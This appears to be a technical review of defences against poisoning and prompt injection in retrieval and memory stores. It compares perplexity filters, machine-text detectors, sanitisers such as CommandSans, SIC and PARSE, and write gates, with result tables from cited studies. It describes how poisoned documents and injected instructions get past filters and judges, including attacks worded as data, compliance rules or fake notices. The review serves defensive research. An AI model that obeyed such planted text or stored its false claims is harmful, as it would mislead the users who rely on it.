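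If the other probabilities stay the same, replacing "two" with a random string that has a probability of 1/8,000 raises the perplexity to 40. Replacing it with the false figure "five", which has a probability of 1/10, raises the perplexity only to 4.3. A cut-off that rejects the random string would admit either warranty period.

Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, scored one set of human-written answers with several versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The median perplexity was 44.3 with the smallest version and 26.4 with the largest. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Some papers also report the logarithm of perplexity, so a score of 40 appears as 3.7.

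Studies often summarise a filter's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off loosens. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the filter tends to rank good documents as more suspicious than poisoned ones. For example, three good documents might have perplexities of 10, 20 and 30, and two poisoned ones 12 and 15. The poisoned document has the higher perplexity in two of the six possible good-poisoned pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33. A filter that rejects high perplexity would remove the good documents at 20 and 30 before either poisoned one. Rejecting low perplexity instead would raise the AUROC to 0.67,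 but the operator has to know in advance whether poisoned documents tend to have higher or lower perplexity than good ones.

### Garbled poison

Some attackers tune a poisoned text to the retriever by swapping tokens until its vector is closer to the question's. This often produces strings that no person would write, which have very high perplexity.

In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and measured the perplexity of the poisoned documents with a small Qwen3 model. Documents from GCG, an attack that searches for token strings, had a median log-perplexity near 5.0, or a perplexity of about 150. The paper's own attack, also called MIRAGE, has a language model write and revise the whole document. Its documents had a median log-perplexity of about 1.0, or a perplexity of about 2.7, as did harmless documents.

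The paper also tests two model judges. GPT-4o mini was asked to separate poisoned documents from harmless ones. Another model ranked the seven attacks' documents by fluency and coherence, without being told which attack each came from. In the table, a rank of 7 is the most fluent. The third column counts only cases where the search returned the poisoned document.

| Attack | Poison retrieved | Answer adopts the false claim | Flagged by GPT-4o mini | Average fluency rank |
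|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | – | 100% | 1.85 |
| DIGA | 0.8% | 0% | 100% | 2.08 |
| CorpusPoisoning | 66.0% | 37.6% | 86.4% | 2.31 |
| Prompt injection | 59.6% | 38.9% | 27.6% | 4.67 |
| PARADOX | 38.8% | 65.0% | 0.6% | 5.67 |
| PoisonedRAG, basic version | 69.6% | 56.3% | 1.1% | 5.79 |
| MIRAGE | 75.7% | 78.3% | 2.6% | 5.64 |

The judges did best on attacks that were already failing. GPT-4o mini flagged every GCG document, but none of them were retrieved. For the three attacks whose documents most often changed the answer once retrieved, it flagged at most 2.6% of documents, and the other judge ranked those three as the most fluent.

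CorpusPoisoning is the exception. Its garbled documents came up in two out of three searches, and GPT-4o mini caught most of them. The model flagged no harmless documents, so on this test a fluency check removed most of the poison from one working attack without losing any harmless text. A stronger judge than GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024, might catch more of the fluent poison, particularly claims that contradict well-known medical facts.

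### Fluent poison

Two studies measured how well perplexity separates fluent poisoned text from ordinary text. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web, collect findings in a local knowledge base and write a report. They compared 300 snippets of user posts, each with a promotional passage added at the end, to 300 ordinary snippets of matching length.

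The poisoned snippets averaged 3.29 under GPT-2 and the ordinary ones 3.51. These figures look like log-perplexities, which would correspond to perplexities of about 27 and 33. This score distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.675. Log-rank, which measures how far down the model's list of predictions each actual token came, had an AUROC of 0.615. Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text that compares the predictions of two models, had an AUROC of 0.650.

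The poisoned snippets had lower perplexity, so the AUROC of 0.675 must come from flagging low perplexity. The conventional filter, which rejects high perplexity, would have an AUROC of about 0.325 and would mostly discard genuine posts. Reversing it helps only a little. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the reported spreads, a filter that catches 80% of the poisoned snippets also flags about half of the ordinary ones. Each poisoned snippet still contained the original post, so scoring only the added passage might separate the two groups better.

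In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested poison that makes a system give vague non-answers. They used Llama-2-7B to score between 236 and 275 adversarial documents for each of three test sets, along with nearly 500 clean passages that the retriever had returned.

| Test set | Mean perplexity, clean | Mean perplexity, adversarial | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
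| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On Natural Questions, a random adversarial document had a slightly better than even chance of scoring higher in perplexity than a random clean one (AUROC 0.548), even though the adversarial documents' average was far lower. The clean scores had a standard deviation of 101.1, and a few passages with enormous perplexities must have pulled up their average. The typical clean passage probably scored about the same as the typical adversarial one or a little lower. An operator who compared only the two averages would wrongly set the filter to reject low-perplexity documents.

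On HotpotQA, clean and poisoned passages have almost equal average scores but the AUROC is 0.760, which again suggests that most clean passages scored low and a few scored very high. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues judge that any useful cut-off there would flag too many legitimate documents. On FiQA, the filter usually rates legitimate passages as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.803, but it would then remove the most fluent legitimate passages first.

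Whether poisoned text scores higher or lower than clean text seems to depend on what else is in the store. Wikipedia is polished, and Llama-2 probably saw much of it in training, so clean Wikipedia passages score low and the poison scores slightly higher. Informal user posts score higher than the poison. A single cut-off would therefore behave differently in a company manual and in a collection of customer comments.

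AUROC describes only filters with one cut-off. The adversarial documents' scores also fell in a narrow range, with a standard deviation of 2.1 on Natural Questions and 1.9 on FiQA. A filter that flags everything in that range might do better than the AUROC figures suggest, although it would probably also flag much harmless text that a model wrote in an even style.

### Changes in perplexity within a document

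A single score for a whole text can hide a garbled passage next to a fluent one. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a defence that checks for such differences between passages within a text.

1. RAGuard splits a text into two halves and computes the log-perplexity of each.
2. It records the difference between the two values, and the larger of the two.
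3. It computes the same figures for 1,000 texts drawn at random from the store. It flags the candidate if the difference falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of that sample, or if the larger value falls in the highest 2.5%.
4. A separate filter flags texts that are unusually similar to the user's question.

These cut-offs come from the store itself, so they adapt to its usual style. By design, steps 1 to 3 could flag up to 7.5% of ordinary texts (three tails of 2.5% each), but the measured rates were lower.

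The table shows results against PoisonedRAG, with 100 target questions per test set. "Missed" is the share of poisoned texts that the method failed to flag, and "false" is its false positive rate. MS MARCO is a set of web search questions.

| Test set | Whole-text perplexity | Two halves (steps 1–3) | Full RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.7% missed, 69.7% false | 10.7% missed, 4.3% false | 3.8% missed, 2.8% false |
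| MS MARCO | 41.6% missed, 39.6% false | 35.0% missed, 2.5% false | 7.6% missed, 3.9% false |
| HotpotQA | 58.7% missed, 70.4% false | 29.5% missed, 4.6% false | 5.9% missed, 9.9% false |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whole-text perplexity flagged a larger share of good texts than of poisoned ones. Comparing the perplexity of each text's two halves worked much better. This comparison helps most when an attacker has joined passages of different kinds or tuned part of a text to the retriever. Cheng and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters.

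However, RAGuard runs after a search, and its similarity filter requires a question. No question exists before a document enters the store, so a write-time version could use only the comparison of halves. That comparison alone missed about a tenth of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions and about a third on the other two datasets.

Cheng and colleagues also tested poison written by GPT-4, and the full system missed only 4.8% to 6.7% of it on the same three sets. They describe this attack as paraphrasing, but in the prompt they print, they give GPT-4 the question and the wanted answer and ask for new text, so the test does not compare one document before and after rewriting. The results also combine all the filters, and the similarity filter may have caught most of the poison, because text written to answer a question tends to resemble the question.

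For two further test sets, Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 model-rewritten entries to a store of 2.68 million entries and 5,000 to another of 8.84 million, so rewritten text made up less than 0.2% of each. In a store heavily enriched with model-written text, most of the 1,000 sampled texts could be model-written, which would shift the cut-offs.

Rewriting would probably weaken RAGuard's comparison of halves. Baidya and colleagues trained a classifier to separate human text from model text, and one of its two most useful features was how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. They attribute this to the more consistent fluency of model text. If the writer model evens out a post when turning it into a note, the difference between halves that RAGuard looks for may disappear. RAGuard could also raise false alarms if an operator stores an informal document and its model-written summary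 as one text, since the join between them could look like one made by an attacker.

### How harmless model-written text scores

The effect of a perplexity filter on an enriched store depends on how ordinary model-written text scores. Baidya and colleagues measured this on two collections of harmless answers. The first, HC3, pairs 23,363 human answers with answers from ChatGPT. For the second, they had Mistral-7B answer 15,000 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations. They matched the lengths of human and model answers to within 20%, so that a detector could not rely on model answers being longer.

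Across five scoring models, the median perplexity of the model answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human answers. With the smallest GPT-2, the medians on HC3 were 11.4 for the model and 44.3 for people, and on ELI5 they were 18.0 and 40.4. Treating low perplexity as a sign of machine writing gave AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93.

In both collections, a filter that used that version of GPT-2 and admitted only texts with a perplexity below 25 would reject more than half of the human answers and admit more than half of the model's. Stricter cut-offs would favour model text even more. A store that uses perplexity to measure quality would therefore tend to admit its own writer model's notes and reject what customers and staff wrote.

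The forum post about coffee machines would therefore probably score better after the writer model had tidied it. This is an inference, because Baidya and colleagues compared different answers to the same question, none of which contained deliberate poison. The models are also several generations old, and a newer writer model or a prompt that asks for a particular style could change the size of the gap.

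### Readability formulas, quality classifiers and model judges

Readability formulas depend even less on a text's content. The Flesch reading ease formula, one of the best known, uses only counts:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Suppose the forum post says "had mine since forever and i'm pretty sure the warranty on these goes for something like five years but anyway use citric acid". This sentence has 23 words and 33 syllables, and it scores about 62. The writer model turns it into "The warranty runs for five years. Use citric acid.", which scores about 80. Changing "five" to "two" would not change the score, because both words have one syllable.

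The score rose partly because the sentences became shorter, and cutting "pretty sure" and "something like" helped shorten them. A filter that rewards readability can therefore favour text that has lost useful warnings about a source.

A trained quality classifier scores documents using a model that learned from rated examples instead of a formula. If the raters preferred clear and informative prose, rewriting would probably raise this score too. None of the poisoning studies described here tested such a classifier, so its effect on rewritten poison can only be inferred.

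Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov considered training a classifier specifically on poisoned posts, but they knew of no labelled collection to train it on, and attackers would keep changing their methods. The classifier would also mistakenly discard genuine posts that recommend a product. Their alternative was to ask a language model about each retrieved text, which would increase model calls by 33% to 61% in the three agents they tested, or by 7% to 11% if only user-generated pages were checked. They calculated these increases but did not measure how much poisoned text the model would catch.

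The ranking in *MIRAGE* is more direct evidence about models that judge document quality. A model judging fluency and coherence ranks several effective attacks above the garbled ones. The ranking includes only poisoned documents, so it does not show whether the model would rank them above harmless ones. Attackers can also use such a judge. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that revises its text, within a fixed number of attempts, until a model rates it at least 4 out of 5 for both coherence and readability.

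Ratings of finished reports can be just as insensitive to sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked all user-generated pages for one agent and had a model rate its reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average over 176 questions fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. They suggest that the rating mostly reflects how well the agent's language model puts a report together. A summary of poor sources could therefore be rated nearly as high as a summary of good ones.

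Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov also examined the reports that agents wrote after reading poison, which resemble the notes a writer model would save. For each successful attack, they compared the poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on different questions about the same topic. For one agent, the average similarity was 0.857 for the poisoned and clean pairs and 0.723 for the baseline pairs. The other two agents showed the same pattern.

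They conclude that checking reports for unusual content would not expose the attack. But the comparison is lenient, because two reports on the same question, even if one is poisoned, should resemble each other more than reports on different questions do. Two clean reports on the same question would make a better baseline. The result still shows that a false recommendation can occupy a small part of an otherwise normal report, where a score for the whole text is unlikely to reveal it.

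### Detectors of machine-written text

An operator might instead try to detect model-written text, on the theory that attackers now use models. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned five small language models to distinguish human answers from model answers, and all five reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on held-out texts from the same collection as their training data.

The detectors did worse on unfamiliar material. DeBERTa, trained on HC3, was tested on 200 ChatGPT answers and 200 human answers from ELI5. Its AUROC was 0.525, close to chance, and it gave the human answers an average probability of 0.85 of being machine-written. A detector trained on one kind of document could therefore reject most human-written text of another kind.

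Prompting a general language model to spot machine text was less accurate still. GPT-4o mini reached an AUROC of 0.847 on HC3 and 0.909 on ELI5. Mistral-7B, which had written the ELI5 answers, scored between 0.363 and 0.540. Baidya and colleagues conclude that a model cannot reliably recognise its own output. That conclusion is broad for a test of one old model, but the result is a reason not to rely on a writer model to pick out its own notes.

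In the same study, a small Qwen model rewrote 200 ChatGPT answers from each collection to make them sound more human, first lightly and then more heavily. The table shows each HC3-trained detector's AUROC for separating the ChatGPT answers in HC3 from 200 human ones, before and after rewriting.

| Detector | Original | Light rewrite | Heavy rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 |
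| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 |

Light rewriting made the text easier to detect for four of the five detectors, possibly because the second model added patterns of its own. DistilBERT's score fell, although Baidya and colleagues report that light rewriting made detection easier in every case. Heavy rewriting lowered every detector's score except DeBERTa's, which stayed slightly above its starting score. Every detector still separated most of the rewritten answers from human ones.

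Encyclopaedic notes are not meant to sound human, so a writer model's notes are probably at least as easy to detect as these rewrites. However, the originals in this experiment were already machine-written and harmless, so it does not measure what happens when a model rewrites a person's false forum post.

None of these studies scored the same poisoned documents before and after enrichment. A test could run poisoned and harmless sources of the same kind through a writer model and score each source along with its summary and question-answer pairs. This could show whether rewriting brings the two groups' scores closer together, as the results on harmless text suggest. The closest measurement on poisoned text is the Binoculars AUROC of 0.650, for posts that had a passage added but were not rewritten afterwards.

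Even a very good detector of machine text would be little use for finding poison in an enriched store. Suppose the store contains 900 legitimate documents that a writer model produced and 10 poisoned ones that also passed through it. A detector that flags 95% of machine text would flag 855 of the legitimate documents and nine or ten of the poisoned ones. About one in 91 flagged documents would be poisoned, the same proportion as in the whole store, so a reviewer would do equally well picking documents at random.

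The platform ran the writer model and can record which documents it produced. If the store also held thousands of human-written documents, these records would narrow the search to model-written text more accurately than the detector would. A detector could add information about incoming sources, for which the platform has no such record. But it would miss the customer who types a false warranty period by hand, and it would flag an accurate manual that the manufacturer drafted with a language model.

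## Experiments on cleaning text before it is stored

A scanner that rejects the forum post about coffee machines also rejects its advice on descaling, whereas a sanitiser could keep that advice. However, researchers built most sanitisers to stop prompt injection in text that an agent is about to read, such as an email or a tool's output, and tested them only on such text. Two studies are closer to testing the cleaning of text before it is stored. In one, a filter cleans text before a model writes question-answer pairs from it. In the other, a model cleans instruction files that agents keep using.

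### Deleting instructions token by token

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) presents a sanitiser based on an old principle of computer security, that data should not contain executable commands. The sanitiser removes every instruction addressed to an AI system, without judging whether it is malicious. A small language model labels the tokens that belong to such instructions, and the system deletes those tokens.

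To train the small model, Das and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the instructions in 4,000 harmless samples from two public datasets. GPT-4 left instructions to human readers unmarked, so the forum post's "use citric acid" should remain after cleaning. For an extended version, they added 5,431 synthetic tool outputs containing injections and inserted random characters into the training text.

They chose a small model because it can label instructions but cannot follow them. When they gave the labelling job to GPT-4 itself, a text got an injection past it by including an instruction to skip certain passages.

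The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, with 629 attack cases. The table shows the extended version.

| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CommandSans | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, CommandSans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
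| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

Two of the models completed four or five fewer tasks with the sanitiser, and GPT-4o completed eight more, so chance may explain much of the difference. A detector that blocked the agent whenever it suspected an injection stopped every attack, but GPT-4o then completed only 7.2% of its tasks.

Results on BIPIA, another injection benchmark, were more mixed. The first version cut attack success from 57.1% to 13.8%, and the extended version only to 26.5%. Neither helped much with questions about program code, where the first version lowered attack success from 35.5% to 35.0%. Das and colleagues found that in these cases CommandSans had removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code that came with them. It would leave a false statement in the text for the same reason.

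One experiment measured how much legitimate text the sanitiser removes by comparing 992 sanitised samples from the SEP benchmark with their clean originals. Only 82% matched exactly, but the extended version scored 0.92 on a measure of overlapping wording, so most of the changes were small. A comparison sanitiser that let 65% of the attacks succeed still matched 95% of the originals, so the scores seem to reflect lost legitimate text more than leftover injections. Even a small change can matter in a knowledge base if it removes a date or the word "not".

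Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent protected by the first version. The attack success rate was 2.8%, compared with 34.4% without the defence. The extended version stopped the attacks that had succeeded by using odd punctuation. One attack got past both versions because it presented its demand as compliance rules instead of a command.

### Rewriting the text and checking the rewriter

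In *Soft Instruction De-Escalation Defense*, Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use a full language model as the sanitiser and add checks in case the text takes control of the model. Their method, Soft Instruction Control (SIC), has five steps.

1. The system appends a harmless control instruction, about cleaning windows, to the incoming text.
2. A language model replaces every instruction in the text with a placeholder.
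3. If the control instruction is still there, the rewriter has failed or has obeyed something in the text, and the system halts.
4. A model checks the whole result for remaining instructions, and can also check it in pieces. If it finds any, the system halts.
5. Otherwise the system removes the placeholders and passes the text to the agent.

Step 3 helps against text that tells the rewriter to change nothing, since a rewriter that follows this order will probably leave the control instruction unchanged too. Walter and colleagues also tried deleting the instructions or rephrasing them as statements, instead of replacing them with placeholders. All three methods stopped every attack in that comparison, but agents completed the most tasks under attack with placeholders and the fewest with rephrasing, which sometimes obscured what the text was about.

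On AgentDojo, SIC reduced the success of fixed attacks to 0% with four different models. With SIC and no attack, GPT-4o completed 55.7% of its tasks. Das and colleagues measured 69.1% for undefended GPT-4o on the same benchmark, so SIC may make an agent fail about one more task in eight, though the two teams' settings may differ. In an example from Walter and colleagues, SIC can turn "Please pay the amount" into "Payment can be made", after which some models no longer make the payment.

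In a further test, an attacker who knew the whole system could revise each attack many times. The attack success rate rose to 15%, still far below the 75% without a defence and the 49% with the next best defence. The successful attacks mostly avoided commands. Some described a workflow as if it were data, some imitated an official notice, and some reported an invented fault that the agent would try to fix.

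An independent test found a much larger loss of performance. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, took 89 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal and removed a necessary detail from each user's request. They put the detail in a file or command output that the agent was likely to read, next to an unrelated instruction. With GPT-5.4 mini, SIC cut the share of runs in which the agent followed the unrelated instruction from 64.6% to 3.4%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 35.7% to 1.1%, because SIC removed the necessary details along with the unrelated instructions. The GPT-5.4 mini figures with SIC come from a single run, but two other models showed the same pattern over three runs each. The share of tasks solved by one of them, MiniMax-M2.7, fell from 36.0% to 10.1%.

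This benchmark is deliberately difficult for sanitisers because every task depends on guidance that the user did not give. But many knowledge bases consist largely of such guidance. If a sanitiser masked all the instructions in a maintenance manual, for example, very little worth storing would remain.

### Scoring sentences and protecting facts

PARSE (Pai, 2026) is a pipeline designed for professional documents, in which phrases such as "the Company shall" are normal. A sanitiser that removed all commanding language would damage them. The pipeline needs no training and consists of calls to two Claude models.

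1. One call identifies the document's field, such as law or medicine. In parallel, another scores how directive the document is, from 0 to 1. Documents below 0.5 get an ordinary paraphrase and skip the remaining steps.
2. For the others, a model labels each sentence as factual, directive or a mixture, scores how likely it is to be an injection, and lists the facts in the factual sentences. A list of phrases normal in the field caps the scores of sentences that contain them at 0.3.
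3. A stronger model rewrites the document. It heavily neutralises sentences that score 0.6 or more, lightly rewrites those between 0.3 and 0.6, and keeps the rest word for word. Every listed fact has to appear in the result.
4. A final call checks that each fact is there. If one is missing, the rewriter tries once more.

Pai tested this on 122 tasks built from real company filings, regulations, medical and scientific abstracts and incident reports, with each document cut to at most 500 words. A language model wrote the tasks and the injections, which imitate the field's vocabulary. PARSE sent 50 documents (41%) through the full process and paraphrased the other 72.

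| Defence | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Paraphrasing everything | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

PARSE stopped more attacks than Llama Guard 4 and let the agent complete more legitimate tasks (86.9% against 64.8%). Llama Guard 4 is a weak baseline here because Meta built it to recognise harmful content, and these injections read like ordinary professional prose. Spotlighting, a stronger baseline, puts markers around retrieved text so that the model can tell it from trusted instructions, without changing the text itself. Of 122 attacks, PARSE let 19 through and spotlighting let 23 through, but the agent completed more tasks with spotlighting. PARSE's improvement over no defence is not statistically significant after Pai corrects for seven comparisons.

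The first step may be a weakness because it sends 59% of documents to plain paraphrasing, which on its own prevented only one of 122 attacks. Pai did not keep the outcomes of individual trials, so nobody can check whether most of the successful attacks came through that route. Usable traces of how PARSE scored sentences exist for only 84 of the 122 documents, and Pai warns that these are not a random sample. In those traces, injected sentences scored 0.406 on average and legitimate ones 0.019, but only 42.2% of the injected sentences reached the 0.6 needed for heavy rewriting.

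Protecting the facts addresses a real problem with paraphrasing. In Pai's example, a company filing gives sales of $380.1 million, up $116.9 million, and divides the increase between existing business and acquisitions. The plain paraphrase mentions "substantial revenue growth" but gives no figures. PARSE would list those figures and check that the rewritten text still contained them.

Pai acknowledges that the same protection helps an attacker who words a demand as a fact. If the model in step 2 puts the demand on the list of facts, the rewriter must keep it, and the check in step 4 prompts the rewriter for it again if it is missing. Pai did not test this kind of attack.

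### Cleaning text that a model will build on

When a writer model enriches a document with question-answer pairs, it may follow an injection in the document, and the result is then stored in its answers. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, for systems that use the pairs to train models or compress documents. They did not index the pairs for search, but the generation step closely resembles the one in EnrichIndex.

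They put a short instruction in the middle of each text chunk, with 512 chunks from each of three document collections, 17 types of instruction and six models. Without cleaning, 87.7% of the answers followed the planted instruction. Three ways of cleaning the chunk first gave very different results:

- A filter that drops sentences and paragraphs matching suspicious keywords or patterns lowered the figure to 12.6% and kept 100.0% of the clean text.
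- ProtectAI's DeBERTa detector, applied to one segment at a time, lowered it to 22.0% and kept 93.0%.
- PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find the injected passages and then deletes them, lowered it only to 66.3% and kept 98.4%.

The simplest filter did best, but the planted instructions were fixed, and many used the kind of wording the filter matches. In Karunanidhi's comparison of scanners, a short pattern list caught none of the indirect injections. Operators should therefore not expect the 12.6% result to hold against attackers who choose their own words.

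Text can distort enrichment even when it contains no instruction. When Alimaskina and colleagues inserted a block of leftover web markup full of names and numbers, 52.6% to 85.3% of the generated questions were about that block, depending on the collection. A filter for instructions would not remove it. Assigning each question a particular sentence in advance reduced the share to between 17.4% and 52.9%. This is a drawback if the store contains false-fact poison, because every sentence may then get its own question, including a passing remark about a warranty.

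### Rewriting skill files

Skill files come closest to a sanitised store. Agents read them repeatedly, and users often download them from public marketplaces. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the files once, before any agent used them, and replaced the originals with the cleaned versions. They tested this on 139 pairs of an injection and a user's task.

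| Agent's model | Attack success, original files | Attack success, cleaned files | Task success, original files | Task success, cleaned files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 7.2% | 80% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% | 5.0% | 88% | 81% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% | 2.9% | 72% | 67% |

Rewriting stopped most attacks, but 17.6% of the injections survived in the cleaned files. These were phrased like ordinary guidance, for example as a step to back up a document to a server after editing it. The rewriter had no information about the user's task or the organisation's systems, so it could not check whether the backup server was real. It reproduced the step as part of the documentation, which may make the step look more legitimate.

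The cleaned files also lost much harmless content. Many skills consist of a main file and several supporting ones, and the rewriter deleted all 150 supporting text files after trying to merge them into the main files. Skills for PowerPoint documents lost 58% of their text and those for Word documents 52%, including details of software libraries and formatting. Of the 139 cleaned main files, 72 still referred to a file that no longer existed.

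Other skills grew because the rewriter added examples and explanations. The spreadsheet skills became 114% longer, and the skills for Git, a version-control program, became 125% longer. The step was intended to remove untrusted text, but it also added new text to the store, and the study does not report how much of that text was correct.

Fujinuma and colleagues also tested having the language model clean a skill each time the agent asks for it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the original wording of the attacks, cleaning in advance worked better (7.2% of attacks succeeded, against 12.9% with cleaning on request). Cleaning on request worked better when they translated or reworded the injections, in a test on 43 combinations chosen because the reworded attacks worked well on them. At least one version of the attack succeeded on 39.5% of these combinations with cleaning in advance, 18.6% with cleaning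 on request, and 81.4% with no defence. Cleaning on request may have done better because the model can see what the agent wants to know, and because most agents ask for only part of a file at a time.

### What changes when the cleaned text is saved

Das, Walter, Pai and their colleagues all gave the cleaned text straight to an agent without storing it. The claims below about using their tools to clean text before it is stored are therefore inferred rather than measured.

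Cleaning documents before storage costs less than cleaning them at retrieval, because the system cleans each document once rather than every time it retrieves it. Pai intends PARSE to run when documents enter a collection and estimates that it costs about $0.01 per document, or $100 for 10,000. Cleaning five retrieved documents for each of 10,000 questions would cost about $500, unless the system saved earlier results. An operator can therefore afford a slower, more careful sanitiser when storing documents.

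Halting before a write is also less disruptive than halting during a task, which stops the user's work. If SIC halts before a write, the store lacks one note, and a person can look at the source later.

When text is cleaned before it is stored, however, its eventual use is unknown. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) defines sanitising as a step that receives both the user's question and the outside text, and tries to keep whatever the task needs, but no question exists yet when a document enters a store. A support team may later want the steps in a complaint email, while a security team may want the exact wording of a fraudulent email, including its instructions.

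Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, show how easily this kind of loss goes unnoticed. A model translating a set of product reviews, one of which contains a planted instruction, can obey the instruction, translate it, or leave it out. A test that counts only successful attacks scores the last two the same, although leaving the instruction out makes the translation incomplete. The researchers measured both obedience and omission for 48 configurations of models and defences, and none did well on both. One defence resisted 97% to 98% of the planted instructions but kept the content the task needed only 43% to 46% of the time. These defences alter the model or its prompt and do not clean the text beforehand, but a sanitiser that deletes instructions makes the same kind of omission.

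An omission or a missed injection also lasts in a store. Suppose 500 later sessions retrieve a note that contains an injection, and the sanitiser misses 5% of injections at random. If it runs at each retrieval, about 25 sessions receive the injection. If it runs once, before the write, the average is the same, but there is a 95% chance that no sessions receive the injection and a 5% chance that all 500 do. A sanitiser that always gives the same output for the same text, such as CommandSans, would make the same mistake in all 500 sessions whether it ran before the write or at retrieval. However, an operator who runs it at retrieval can correct the mistake for the remaining sessions by installing a better version.

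An operator who cleans text before storing it should keep the original document outside the searchable store. The operator can then restore a deleted sentence or clean the document again when a better tool arrives. Cleaning should also come before the writer model reads the source, because the model may turn an instruction into a statement.

### The forum post, with and without an instruction

Suppose a second version of the forum post adds a sentence telling the assistant to save the five-year warranty as a rule for every customer. The table shows each design's expected response to both versions, though nobody has run this test.

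| Sanitiser | Original post | Post with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| CommandSans | Changes nothing, because no sentence addresses an AI system. | Deletes the added sentence and keeps the warranty claim. |
| Soft Instruction Control | Masks the advice to use citric acid and keeps the warranty claim. | Masks the advice and the added sentence, and keeps the warranty claim. |
| PARSE | Probably paraphrases the post, with the five-year figure as part of its meaning. | Neutralises the added sentence if it scores highly, and keeps the warranty period as a listed fact. |

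The false sentence survives in all six cases. SIC would halt and store nothing if it found leftover instructions, but once it has masked them, the warranty claim passes. SIC also does the most harm to the original post, because it removes the correct advice and leaves the mistake. PARSE would protect the figure by making a rewriter that dropped it by accident put it back. A paraphrase might also drop the poster's words "pretty sure", which would launder the claim by hiding the poster's doubt.

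The added sentence could even make the outcome worse. An operator who sees in the log that the sanitiser removed an injection may assume that the rest of the post, which the attacker also wrote, is safe.

A sanitiser can remove a false statement if someone has decided in advance which kind of statement to distrust. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a rule-based sanitiser that makes no model calls. It removes several forms of injected instruction, as well as any claim in incoming data that a payee's bank account has changed, together with the new account number. The rule can remove such claims whether or not they are true, because payment fraud often takes this form and an organisation can confirm a real change another way. The coffee-machine manufacturer could write a similar rule that cuts any statement about warranty length from text that did not come from its own legal department. That would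 stop the five-year claim in both versions of the post, but it would need a reliable record of where each text came from, and it would not stop a false claim on a subject that nobody had listed.

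## Experiments on refusing or holding a write

A *gate* is a check on a whole candidate memory. It can admit the candidate, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves it or a second source confirms it.

In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) describes a system that holds a write by storing the new entry with a marker that hides it from searches. A reviewer sees how the entry would change the current contents, then approves or rejects it. An optional feature approves writes automatically once the reviewer has approved a set number of similar ones. This saves work, but a false memory that resembles earlier approved ones would get in without human review.

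Sanitisers look for instructions, so they left the false warranty period in the forum post. Researchers have tested gates that use other criteria, mainly whether the source supports the memory and which channel the memory came from.

### Checking a memory against its source

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, designed a gate against details that a writer model invents. It works in four steps:

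1. The writer model extracts a candidate fact from a source, such as a document or a turn in a conversation.
2. A language model reads the source and the fact, and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the source supports the fact. The prompt forbids outside knowledge.
3. The gate repeats this rating five times and averages the scores.
4. The system saves the fact if the average is at least 0.7, and otherwise discards it.

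A fact with scores of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 averages 0.8, so the system would save it. A faster version uses a single yes-or-no question and compares the model's probabilities for the two answers. It takes 23 to 28 milliseconds per fact instead of 264 to 363, but with all four models tested, it saved more wrong facts from long conversations.

Zhang and Li use three measures:

contamination rate = wrong memories admitted ÷ all memories admitted

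admission precision = correct memories admitted ÷ all memories admitted = 1 − contamination rate

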